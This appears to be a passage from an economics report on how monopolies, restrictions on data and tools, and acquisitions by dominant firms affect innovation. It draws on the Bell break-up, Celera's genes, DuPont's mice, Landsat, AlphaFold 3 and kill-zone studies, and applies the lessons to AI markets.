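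Bell's rivals kept complaining, and in 1974 the government sued again. This time AT&T agreed, in 1982, to give up its local telephone companies, and completed the split on 1 January 1984. The local companies became seven independent firms that had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. They could not manufacture equipment, so they had no reason to favour Western Electric, whose share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of US companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

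Watzinger and Schnitzer compared 232 narrow technical fields in which Bell had been active before the lawsuit with 6,144 closely related fields in which it had not. Patenting in the two sets moved in parallel until the announcement. Afterwards, patents by US inventors rose by 19% more in Bell's fields (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Unlike in 1956, most of the increase came from established inventors. Firms that already held patents in the same part of the field supplied 51% of it, and firms with no earlier patents 37%.

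Many people had feared that the break-up would harm Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents Bell would have filed without it by combining the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric in proportions that matched Bell's record up to 1981. By this estimate, Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year after the break-up, a fall of 24%, but about 16 more a year that ranked among the most cited tenth in their field. Competition seems to have pushed Bell towards its better ideas, though a combination of other companies is only a rough comparison for one as unusual as Bell.

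The break-up also increased the variety of inventions. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted how many of the patent office's narrow categories, such as different ways of linking computers in a network, received at least one patent each year. The number rose by 7.0% more in Bell's fields than in the others, and by 8.9% more when they left out Bell's own patents. They conclude that Bell had been trying too few approaches.

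The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because 19% more patents would fill more categories even if inventors were no more adventurous. Two other measures address this problem. Patents in these fields cited Bell's work about 25% less, which suggests inventors were moving away from Bell's approach. The patents' wording also became less similar to that of earlier patents, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

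Other changes in the early 1980s could have raised the number of patents, including a new patent court, the arrival of software patents and looser rules for data services. Leaving out software and data patents reduces the increase only to 16%, and telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4% to 6% of sales. A worldwide boom in telephone technology that began at the same time is harder to rule out, because foreign inventors also took out more US patents in these fields, though Watzinger and Schnitzer think this may reflect the newly opened market. They found a similar 15% increase in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Standard Oil had used its control of oil transport much as Bell used its local lines.

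### Electricity and the factory

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described electricity as a technology whose pace depended mainly on its users. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often first replaced the engine with a big motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. A factory no longer needed a heavy building to hold up the shafts, so its owner could put up a lighter, single-storey one, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one section without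 stopping the rest. But that meant a new building, and owners had little reason to scrap a factory that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of plant.

Productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. Cheaper power from large utilities encouraged the change, so suppliers mattered to some extent. But factories also had to be rebuilt, which no patent ruling could have done. Similarly, if a hospital or law firm is slow to find good uses for AI, that is weak evidence that the model's owner is holding it back.

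### From Bell's patents to AI models

The Bell lesson that applies best to AI is that opening a technology helps most where its owner can't keep other firms from reaching customers. The note-taking start-up sells to hospitals, which OpenAI doesn't own, so better access to models should help it more than free patents helped telephone makers in 1956. This would change if doctors came to reach most software through a model owner's assistant that favoured its owner's tools.

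The start-up also lacks the other protection that newcomers had in 1956, a ban on the owner entering their markets. OpenAI already sells clinical tools, which is a reason to expect less from guaranteed access to AI models than the 17% suggests. Opening the AI market may also bring smaller gains because Bell was close to a monopoly, while the leading AI developers already compete with each other.

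Opening model weights is also very different from opening patents. The 1956 decree only had to remove a legal barrier to using published designs, and the patents would have expired anyway. The leading AI developers keep the weights of their best models secret, and that secrecy has no expiry date. A similar order would have to make them either hand over the weights, which they could never take back, or keep running the models for others at a fair price.

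The 1956 decree came after a seven-year lawsuit, when the patents it covered had on average seven and a half years left. An AI model that was the best in the world at the start of such a lawsuit would be worth little by the end. A useful order would therefore have to cover future models, which could reduce the reward for making them. The decree mostly avoided this problem because it made old inventions free but let Bell charge for new ones. Bell's steady research after 1956 is also a poor guide to how an AI company would respond, because Bell was a regulated monopoly, while an AI company has to pay for its next model out of sales or investors' money.

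For these reasons, the transistor licences of 1952 are probably a better model for AI than the decree. Bell charged for a new invention, but it offered every company the same terms and taught them how to use it. The decree made the patents free four years later, but this added little. If AI works the same way, developers would gain most from stable terms and good technical information, and an owner could provide both without giving its models away.

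## What happens to research when its tools and data are privately held?

Bell's licences let others use designs that anyone could already read in the patent records. Scientists also depend on things that patent records don't contain, such as laboratory animals, data and software. An owner can withhold these or attach conditions to their use. In several cases the conditions applied to some research inputs but not to similar ones, or ended on a known date, so economists could compare what scientists did with and without the conditions.

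### The genes that Celera sequenced first

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990. Its laboratories posted each new sequence on the internet within 24 hours. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to do the same job in three years. It stopped in 2001 after publishing an incomplete draft, which included 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet reached. The public project had sequenced all of these genes by 2003. Until then, Celera controlled the data on them through contracts.

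Anyone could look at Celera's data for free after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially, and academics could publish research based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data also had to negotiate a licence.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. She counted the papers that linked each gene to a disease or other trait and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it.

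| | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–09 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least tentative evidence of a link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with strong evidence of a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Celera's terms don't explain the whole gap. Some public laboratories had started with genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams accounted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, about 15% of the average. The gap in diagnostic tests fell to 1.4 percentage points, about 23% of the average.

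She then followed the same genes over time, which removes any fixed difference between them. Scientists published about 0.11 more papers a year on a gene once the public project had sequenced it, compared with an average of 0.24. The increase came in the first year and lasted until her data ended in 2009, so scientists were not simply holding back finished papers until the restriction lifted.

Her third test used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications on a gene did not predict which year it was sequenced. The number of papers on each group rose in the year it became public, and the two groups soon attracted similar numbers. But several years later, the genes sequenced in 2003 still had fewer known links to traits. The results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research for each extra year a gene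 was under Celera's terms, and never making it up.

Academics could use the data for free, but unclear restrictions put them off. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Many biologists at the time also hoped to commercialise their work and could not easily tell where academic use ended.

A company with an idea for a test had to describe it to Celera to get a licence, even though Celera made gene-based products itself. Celera also seems to have negotiated most licences after companies had done their research, when it could demand more because they had already spent the money. In Green and Scotchmer's theory, the two sides avoid this by agreeing on terms before the research, but that is harder when the owner doesn't know the company's costs, and Celera may not have known them.

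Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced research and products by 20% to 30% overall, but some of that work may have moved to other genes instead of disappearing. She compares Celera's terms with a world in which Celera sequenced the same genes and gave the data away, though without Celera, nobody would have had those sequences in 2001.

Celera may even have sped up the sequencing of the other genes. After it announced its plans, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera with the change. If they were right, getting much of the rest sooner was well worth a delay of up to two years on 6% of human genes. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera in return for opening the data could have kept the benefit without the delay.

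### Why gene patents had so little effect

Celera's contracts did measurable harm, but Sampat and Williams (2019) found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that gene patents, which lasted up to twenty years, had on average no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Simply comparing patented with unpatented genes would have been misleading, because the patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented. They also used differences between patent examiners, some of whom approve applications more readily than others, so approval depends partly on luck.

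Celera's users had to accept its contract terms before they saw any sequences, so the terms bound even the most cautious academics. A gene patent, by contrast, is published, so a laboratory can read it and work on the gene without asking anyone. The owner then has to discover the work and decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost. This explanation fits the surveys of biomedical researchers that Williams cites, in which scientists changed their projects when they could not get materials, data or software.

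Sampat and Williams compared genes in granted patent applications with genes in rejected ones. A gene in a rejected application may still have spent years under the threat of a patent, and if that threat alone put researchers off, it would have affected both groups. Their result is therefore better evidence about the effect of granting a patent than about the effect of allowing gene patents at all. An average can also hide a few genes whose owners enforced their rights aggressively.

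### DuPont's mice

Engineered mice help distinguish the effects of a patent from the effects of how its owner uses it. Researchers study human diseases in genetically altered mice, and by the 1990s they had three main methods of making them, all patented. The "knock-out" method deletes a gene, the "Onco" method inserts genes that make the mouse prone to cancer, and the "Cre-lox" method switches a gene off in one tissue or organ. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, and a non-profit repository, the Jackson Laboratory, supplied them at about the cost of breeding them.

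DuPont, which controlled the patents on the other two, did enforce them. A university that wanted a licence had to report its progress to the company every year, limit informal exchanges of mice between colleagues, and promise DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial product that came out of the work, a condition economists call a reach-through right. Few universities signed. Some scientists swapped mice privately, often in return for being named as an author, and the Jackson Laboratory defied DuPont by distributing Onco mice without a licence. Scientists needed at least 18 months to make a new mouse of their own.

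The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated an end to most of DuPont's restrictions on academic use of Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Onco mice in 1999. Academics then needed only a one-page agreement, and DuPont gave up its claims on their later discoveries. DuPont could still profit from commercial uses, according to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, tracked citations to the papers describing 2,171 mice. Researchers who use a mouse normally cite its paper, so citations roughly measure the research done with it. Citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers rose by 30% relative to papers on knock-out and naturally occurring mice, whose terms of use had not changed. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a short adjustment period and 43% after that.

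Most of the new work came from people who had not used that mouse before:

| Citations to the affected mice from | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| Senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| Senior authors who had | +13% (could be chance) |
| Institutions that had not cited it before | +27% |
| Institutions that had | +13% |

The newcomers also took the research in new directions. For each paper, Murray and colleagues counted the citation-database keywords that had never appeared in earlier work on the same mouse. New keywords normally become rarer over time, because later studies of a mouse cover similar ground. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), their number kept falling for knock-out mice after the agreements but rose for Cre-lox and Onco mice.

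Conditions on access should narrow research as well as slow it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the paperwork and risk of a DuPont licence cost a laboratory the equivalent of $20,000, and a successful study is worth $200,000 to it. A safe study with a 50% chance of success is worth $100,000 on average, so the laboratory signs. An odd idea from another field with a 5% chance is worth only $10,000, so the laboratory doesn't try it. If access cost $1,000, both studies would go ahead. A laboratory that already has a licence can try the odd idea, but the people most likely to think of it may work elsewhere.

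The two agreements also helped different kinds of research. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get by any route, and after 1998 their extra citations came from basic science journals. Researchers could already get Onco mice without a licence if they were willing to take the legal risk, which grew as work moved towards a product. The extra citations for Onco mice came from more applied journals. So lack of access to the tool seems to have held back early exploration, while uncertainty about who would own the results held back the later stages.

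The agreements covered only 130 of the 2,171 mice, and only 28 of those were Cre-lox mice, so a few popular mice could influence the results. NIH may also have pushed hardest for the tools that scientists were about to need most. Murray and colleagues found no sign of this in the years before the agreements, when citations to the affected mice and to knock-out mice moved together.

The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) adds that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is reassuring about academics, who make new strains mostly for reputation and grants. It is weaker evidence about whether a company like DuPont would pay for the next method, because DuPont already had the patents when it agreed to the new terms and could still charge commercial users.

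### Satellite pictures at $4,400 each

Price was a bigger obstacle for scientists who used Landsat, a series of American satellites that has photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and banned users from sharing them. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study needed at least six images, covering three areas on two dates each to show change, so its minimum cost for images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

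Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, collected about 24,000 publications that used Landsat satellite data. The number published each year grew quickly before 1985, stalled while a private operator ran the program, and grew quickly again after 1995. Research in the earth and environmental sciences as a whole showed no such break.

To get better evidence of causation, Nagaraj and colleagues divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across, each the size of one image. Because of clouds and technical faults, some blocks had many usable pictures by 1985 and others had few. Cheaper access should have mattered more where there were more pictures to buy. They estimate that it tripled the number of papers per year on well-photographed blocks relative to the others. The chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose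 by only about half, which suggests that many of the extra papers were about places scientists were already studying.

Even so, the research became more varied. Growth was fastest among authors from poorer countries and lower-ranked universities. After 1995, papers by newcomers introduced 3,982 places that no Landsat study had covered, against 1,965 from papers with an established user among the authors. Part of the difference arose because newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to add a new place. Newcomers often worked closer to home. For example, one Chinese group used the images to study a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan, which Western users had not studied.

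The evidence on variety is weaker than the evidence on quantity. Nagaraj and colleagues describe who entered and what they studied, but they did not use the comparison between blocks in this analysis, and science in China and other middle-income countries was growing quickly anyway. The price cut and the right to share also happened at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered more. According to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*, the government made the images free online in 2008, and downloads, scientific work and practical uses all grew substantially afterwards.

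### When Twitter closed its free feed

Until 2023, academics could download up to ten million posts a month for free through the API of Twitter (now X), and they used these to study elections, disease outbreaks and false rumours. In February 2023 the company announced that it would end free access. Large volumes of data then cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

In November 2023 Reuters reported on a survey of 167 researchers by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association that campaigns for access to platform data. The researchers listed 30 projects that were cancelled, 47 that had stalled, 27 that had moved to another platform and 47 that were continuing. People who had lost access were more likely to answer, so these figures don't measure the share of all Twitter research that stopped. But they suggest that some researchers moved their work elsewhere, as Williams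 suspected of research on Celera's genes. A study of how a rumour spread on Twitter, however, can't use data from another site.

### AlphaFold, first open and then closed

The closest comparison with general-purpose AI comes from biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain.

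DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 with its scientific paper in July 2021, and in early 2022 it opened the model's weights to commercial users too. With a European research institute, it also put predicted structures for about 200 million proteins online for free. The Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, reported in 2025 that structural biologists who used AlphaFold 2 later published more new experimental structures than non-users. But early users may have been more productive anyway, and the comparison measures the value of the tool more than the value of giving it away.

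AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind published it in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code. Scientists could use a website that limited them to a few predictions a day, offered only a short list of small molecules and banned commercial use, so a chemist could not test a newly designed drug there. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to design its own drugs. After many scientists protested, DeepMind released the code in November 2024 and let academics apply for the weights. It still barred commercial use and training similar models on the predictions.

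By then rivals had started to rebuild AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could use freely, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, produced Protenix. In June 2025 Boltz-2 added estimates of how tightly a drug binds to its target, which AlphaFold 3 did not offer. OpenFold, a group of universities and companies, released a preview of its own version that October.

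The restriction probably slowed some users for a few months, mostly companies and chemists working with unusual molecules. Nobody has a good measure of the loss, and one would be hard to get. Open alternatives came so soon that researchers can't compare a long closed period with an open one, as they could for Celera's genes.

The restriction on AlphaFold 3 also seems to have provoked competition, though it was not the only cause. Although AlphaFold 2 was open, OpenFold had already rebuilt it because DeepMind had not published its training code. With AlphaFold 3, several teams spent money and computing power building roughly the same model, which was wasteful at first. But their later versions began to differ, and biologists probably ended up with more models to choose from than if everyone had downloaded DeepMind's.

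Others rebuilt AlphaFold 3 quickly because the *Nature* paper described the method in detail and most of the training data came from a public archive of protein structures. This made AlphaFold 3 more like a patented invention, whose method is public, than a trade secret. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported results from a stronger drug-design system but published neither the model nor its method, so rivals have much less to work from. Makers of leading language models also keep their methods largely secret, and training such a model costs far more than training a protein model.

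### Which restrictions did the harm

Owners did the most harm when they controlled the input itself and made every user accept conditions before getting it, as Celera, DuPont and Landsat's private operator could. A patent alone was not enough, as the gene patents and the unenforced patent on knock-out mice illustrate. Price mattered for satellite images, but Celera's terms discouraged even academics who paid nothing, and few universities would accept DuPont's reporting requirements and claims on later products.

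Research became slower and less diverse when its tools and data were privately held. The best evidence that it slowed comes from Celera's genes, because the public project lifted the restriction from similar genes in different years. For diversity, the mice are the best evidence, because the agreements had a clear effect on newcomers and a much smaller one on established users. Similarly, after the 1956 decree, small newcomers did most of the new work with Bell's patents. So if scientists already using a tool are doing well, their output can hide most of the damage.

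A rented AI model is more like Celera's database than a gene patent. Users have to agree to the owner's terms before sending requests, and the owner can see the requests and cut off access without going to court. A scientist who can't tell whether a rule covers her project may choose a safer project, and her decision wouldn't appear in a log of refused requests. But these cases all concern inputs that already existed, so they can't show how many genes, mice or models people would have produced if they had expected to give them away.

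DuPont and DeepMind made similar compromises, each offering its tool on easy terms to academics but not to companies. This protects the owner's income while restoring much of the variety in university research. It does little for a start-up that wants to sell a diagnostic test or design a drug, and Celera's terms held back diagnostic tests, among other products. Small drug companies could use a model like AlphaFold 3 mainly because someone else had built one and given it away.

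## Do purchases by dominant firms deter start-ups or attract them?

Celera, DuPont and DeepMind set terms for the people who used their tools. A dominant firm can also buy its users' companies, as OpenAI did with the health start-up Torch. Such a purchase may encourage other founders by showing that somebody will pay for a company like theirs. It may also discourage them, because the next health start-up has to compete with OpenAI, which owns Torch's product.

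The prospect of being bought can attract start-ups, and the purchase itself can then deter new ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a start-up costs 10 to found and has a one in ten chance of success. If a successful company could earn 80 on its own, the average return is 8, so nobody founds one. If a large firm would pay 150 for a successful company, the average return is 15, so investors fund several. The large firm buys the best of them. Because it now has the technology, it would pay only 50 for another. The average return falls to 5, and funding stops. A comparison of the years before and after the purchase would show a drop in funding, although no start-up would have existed without the prospect of a sale.

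The prospect of being bought can attract start-ups, which economists call "entry for buyout". It matters a great deal in software, where founders and investors have few other ways to cash in. Eisfeld (2024), in *Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets*, calculates that over 90% of successful venture-backed start-ups in enterprise software (programs for businesses) sold to another firm instead of listing on a stock exchange, compared with about half in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. Start-ups can also be deterred by a "kill zone", a product area that investors and founders avoid because they expect a dominant firm to buy, copy or crush entrants.

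### Why users might wait for the merger

Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) argue in *Kill Zone* that the expectation of a purchase by a dominant firm can itself push down the price of a start-up. This could explain how such purchases deter start-ups, even though the prospect of a good price would seem to attract them.

In their model, a new platform has better technology than the established one, but to succeed it needs app designers to adapt their apps and customers to give up the old platform. Both steps take effort. If everyone expects the established platform to buy the newcomer soon and build in the better technology, app designers and customers can get the benefit without that effort by waiting. The newcomer then has few customers when it negotiates its sale, so it gets a low price. In an earlier version of *Kill Zone*, the people who wait are potential customers.

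The share of customers who switch is

$$n = \frac{m\,[\theta - (1-p)\lambda]}{\bar{c}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of periods until the merger, $\theta$ is the newcomer's quality advantage, and $\lambda$ is the value of a full set of apps to a customer. The share of designers who adapt is $p$, and $\bar{c}$ is the highest switching cost of any customer. A designer adapts if $n \times m$ is at least $s$, where $n$ is the number of customers reached and $s$ is the cost of adapting.

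Suppose $\theta = 3$, $\lambda = 2$, $\bar{c} = 20$ and $s = 1$. If the merger is five periods away, a quarter of customers would switch even if no designer adapted. A designer would then gain 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, more than the cost of adapting, so all designers adapt and 75% of customers switch. If the merger is one period away, only 15% would switch even if every designer adapted. A designer would then gain only 0.15, so none adapts.

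| | Merger after five periods | Merger after one period |
|---|---|---|
| Designers who adapt | All | None |
| Customers who switch | 75% | 5% |
| Newcomer's share of the technology's total advertising income | 75% | 5% |

The last row assumes that advertisers pay the same for each customer on either platform. The merger then creates no extra income to bargain over, and the newcomer gets only what its customers are worth. At a founding cost of 30% of the total income, investors would fund the newcomer only if they expected the merger to take a while.

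So quick approval of mergers can reduce entry, but it is certain to do so only if the established platform has enough bargaining power. A newcomer that can demand much of the gain from merging may do better under quick approval. Slow approval also makes customers wait longer for the better technology. Kamepalli and colleagues prefer a rule that makes platforms work together, so that the newcomer's customers keep their apps and contacts. This removes the penalty $(1-p)\lambda$ from the formula.

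The economic model describes social networks better than clinical software, since a hospital choosing a note-taking tool hardly cares how many apps run on it. It fits a new developer of general-purpose AI somewhat better than it fits clinical software, because software firms would have to rewrite and retest their products for the new AI, and they might not bother if they expected OpenAI or Google to buy the developer within a year. But the economic model assumes that customers use only one platform, while many businesses already pay several AI suppliers and can send part of their work to a newcomer.

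### Competing with a stronger incumbent

Teh, Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *Acquisition-induced kill zones*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on customers waiting. An established firm faces two start-ups, each working on something that could replace its product. The firm buys one, and the other has to decide whether to continue.

Suppose two start-ups each have a project that costs 30 and has an even chance of success. A start-up that succeeds alone earns 100, and if both succeed they earn 40 each. A successful start-up therefore earns 70 on average, and starting the project is worth 0.5 × 70 − 30 = 5. If the established firm owns the other project, it is a tougher rival, and the start-up earns only 10 when both succeed. Its average earnings from success fall to 55 and the project is worth 0.5 × 55 − 30 = −2.5, so the founders give up or turn to a different product.

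The established firm may then abandon the project it bought. If its old product earns 80 and the new one would earn 100, developing the new one is worth only 10 (0.5 × 20), less than the cost of 30. It would revive the project only if another firm threatened its market.

The purchase is still a bargain for the established firm. Without it, the firm keeps its 80 only if both start-ups fail, which happens a quarter of the time, so it expects 20. With it, the firm keeps 80, so it would pay up to 60 for a company that was worth 5 on its own. The prospect of such a price attracts founders who mainly want to be bought, while the purchase drives away founders who wanted to compete. According to *Acquisition-Induced Kill Zones*, blocking only some purchases may be best for consumers, since others combine useful skills or assets.

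This is a theory without data, and it is strongest when the new product would wipe out the old one. If the established firm could keep a good part of its profit after a start-up succeeded, it would buy less often. A dominant firm may also not need to buy start-ups to influence what they make. In Shelegia and Motta's model in *The "kill zone"*, the threat of copying can be enough to steer a start-up away from a substitute for the dominant firm's product and towards something that complements it.

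### What happened after real purchases

Kamepalli and colleagues looked at nine software companies that Google or Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2016. For each one, they measured early-stage venture capital for start-ups with similar business descriptions as a share of all software investment. In the three years after a purchase, that share fell by more than 40% and the number of deals by more than 20%. After 178 large software purchases by other buyers, investment in similar start-ups grew by more than 40%, according to Chicago Booth's *An Economist Debunks ‘Gone with the Wind’*.

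Nine purchases are very few, and seven were Google's. Investment had also been falling before the purchases, for both groups of buyers. It recovered after the other buyers' purchases but kept falling after Google's and Facebook's.

Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, studied far more purchases, made by Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. Using the Crunchbase database, which sorts start-ups into more than 740 product markets, they tracked the rate of new firms and venture funding in each market from 2002 to 2021. They then matched markets where one of the six had bought its first company with markets in the same industry group where the number of firms had been growing at a similar rate. This left 474 American markets, 123 of them affected by a purchase, and 475 European markets, 76 of them affected.

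They report that the difference in funding fell by 678 percentage points in the US and 56 in Europe. Before the first purchase, affected American markets had about 805% more funding than the matched ones, or nine times as much. Four years after it, they had 127% more, so their funding relative to the matched markets had fallen by about three-quarters. Braesemann (2026), in *When big tech plays like Man United*, describes funding in the affected American markets as six times lower than in similar ones, but it was still more than twice as high.

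Affected European markets went from 44% above the matched markets to 12% below them, though either gap could be due to chance. The rate at which new firms appeared fell by about a sixth relative to the matched markets in both places.

If a market has nine times the usual funding, that funding will probably fall whether or not anyone buys a company there. Koski and colleagues argue that affected and matched markets moved in parallel before the purchases. But their estimates for purchases made between 2005 and 2011, which they could follow longest, suggest the gap was already closing. Funding in the affected markets was 7.8 times the matched level three years before the first purchase and 4.2 times a year later. The researchers also accept that investors may have lost interest because the best company in the field had gone, as in the example at the start of this section.

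Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, found that acquisitions attracted venture investment to similar companies. They studied 750 American technology start-ups that any kind of buyer acquired between 2014 and 2016. They grouped each start-up with companies that had similar descriptions, and compared these niches with 1,825 niches around similar start-ups that had stayed independent. Venture investment rose by about $16 million a year per niche, which they describe as a tripling. The chance that a new company in the niche raised venture capital in a given year rose by about seven percentage points.

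They think a purchase works as a signal. Outsiders know little about a young company's prospects, and a buyer that spends money on one shows them that the field may be worth entering. The effect was weaker where more start-ups were already competing, as we would expect if investors feared that rivalry would reduce profits. It was stronger after purchases by private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them. Jin once worked at Amazon, and she and Wagman have advised some companies that the study covers. Both have also worked for the US Federal Trade Commission.

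*Tech Giants and New Entry Threats* (2024) compared start-ups whose products resembled those of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google or Microsoft with start-ups whose products resembled those of five other large firms, such as Adobe and Oracle. From 2012, the chance of a second round of funding fell by 7 percentage points for start-ups similar to the tech giants and rose by 5.7 points for those similar to the other firms. Start-ups in the first group were also more likely to close. The funding gap disappeared for companies that first raised money between 2016 and 2018, perhaps because regulators and journalists were watching the giants by then.

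That study found no systematic evidence that the giants' purchases reduced entry. Being close to the giants did the harm, mainly to start-ups without patents and in fields where a product gains value as more people use it. In deals with a known price, the giants paid an average of $1.75 billion per company, compared with $198 million for other technology buyers. Founders might reasonably accept a lower chance of survival for the chance to sell at that price.

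### Why the studies disagree

Eisfeld points out that none of these comparisons can detect founders who started companies because a sale was possible, since they look only at what happens after a purchase. To estimate that effect, she built a model of founders' decisions in enterprise software. In the model, founders weigh the chance of selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange against the profit from competing, which depends on how many rivals they have and on past purchases by large firms in the same field.

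She then simulated different merger rules. Blocking every purchase of a start-up reduced entry by 8% to 20% in markets where start-ups earned little from competing compared with selling. Blocking only the purchases that large firms made in their own field raised entry by over 4% in the affected markets. She calls the second result suggestive because it assumes that such purchases caused the fall in entry that followed them, though other changes in those markets might explain it.

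| Study | Buyers | What counts as a market | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamepalli and colleagues | Google and Facebook, nine large purchases | Start-ups with descriptions similar to the target's | Purchases of 2006–16 | Investment share down over 40% |
| Koski and colleagues | Six technology giants | Crunchbase product categories | 2002–21 | US funding down about three-quarters relative to matched markets |
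| Jin and colleagues | All buyers, 750 purchases | Small niches of similar start-ups | Purchases of 2014–16 | Investment roughly tripled |
| *Tech Giants and New Entry Threats* | Five technology giants | Start-ups most similar to a giant's products | 2005–18 | Less follow-on funding in 2012–15, then no difference |
| Eisfeld | All buyers, by type | Groups of competing software products | Simulation | Entry down 8–20% in some markets if no purchases are allowed |

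Much of the disagreement comes from which buyers each study covers. Only 27 of the 750 purchases that Jin and colleagues studied were by the five technology giants. They found no significant difference between those purchases and the rest, but their estimate is so imprecise that investment after a giant's purchase could have been anywhere from 93% lower to ten times higher than after another buyer's. Their main result is therefore about ordinary buyers, and it agrees with the recovery that Kamepalli and colleagues saw after purchases by firms other than Google and Facebook.

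The results also depend on how each study defines a market. The niches in Jin and colleagues' study held fewer than three active venture-backed companies on average before the purchase. Their similarity measure doesn't distinguish rivals from companies with complementary products. A niche could therefore show growth even if investors had stopped funding the buyer's rivals and funded add-ons to its products instead, which is what Shelegia and Motta would expect in a kill zone.

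The comparison groups also differ. Jin and colleagues excluded 3,407 possible comparison niches that were too close to a purchase, which kept the purchase's signal from affecting the comparison group. But the remaining niches had only about a third as much earlier investment as the niches where purchases occurred. In the study by Koski and colleagues, investors may have moved money from affected markets into the matched ones, which would exaggerate the loss.

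The sizes of both estimates are not very reliable because of how the studies handle years without funding. Both use logarithms, which are undefined at zero, so Koski and colleagues replaced zero with $1,000 and Jin and colleagues added one dollar to every total. With the added dollar, a niche that goes from nothing to a single $7 million round counts as having grown by a factor of millions. If the seven-point rise in new rounds came in niches that would otherwise have received nothing, it would by itself produce over four-fifths of the estimated tripling.

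Counting rounds avoids the problem, and by that measure Jin and colleagues found an increase of over 40%. Their main method showed this increase only after they adjusted for how active each niche had been beforehand, though a second method showed an increase with or without that adjustment.

The evidence that the chance of selling a company attracts founders is fairly good, because Eisfeld's model and investors' behaviour after ordinary purchases both support it. The evidence that the largest firms' purchases deter entry is weaker, because the three studies that support this rely on few purchases, on markets that were already cooling, or on a simulation.

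### Buying a product to stop it

Unlike a kill zone, which concerns companies that are never founded or funded, a killer acquisition concerns a project that already exists. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, use the term for cases in which an established firm buys an innovative one to shut down its competing project. For example, the drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a hormone treatment called Acthar and acquired the rights to Synacthen, a possible competitor. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Questcor did this to protect its monopoly.

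The earlier example shows why buying a project and then closing it can be profitable. Because of the efficiency effect, the monopolist would outbid a newcomer for even the tiny cost improvement. If finishing the work costs 60, the newcomer would have finished it, since the improvement is worth 80 to it. The monopolist won't, because the replacement effect means the improvement adds only 41 to its own profit.

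Such cases are easiest to study in the drug industry because companies have to report clinical trials, so researchers can see which projects stop. Cunningham and colleagues found that buyers were less likely to continue developing a drug when it overlapped with one they already sold, especially when they faced little competition. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the purchases in their sample were killer acquisitions. Although that share is small, losing a single drug can matter a great deal to patients.

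In software, a discontinued product is weaker evidence of a killer acquisition. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Gautier and Lamesch of 175 purchases by the five technology giants between 2015 and 2017, which found that the buyers had stopped supplying, maintaining or upgrading a substantial portion of the products under their original names. But a buyer may have wanted the engineers, or moved the best features into its own product. Calling such a closure a killer acquisition requires knowing that the product would otherwise have survived and competed.

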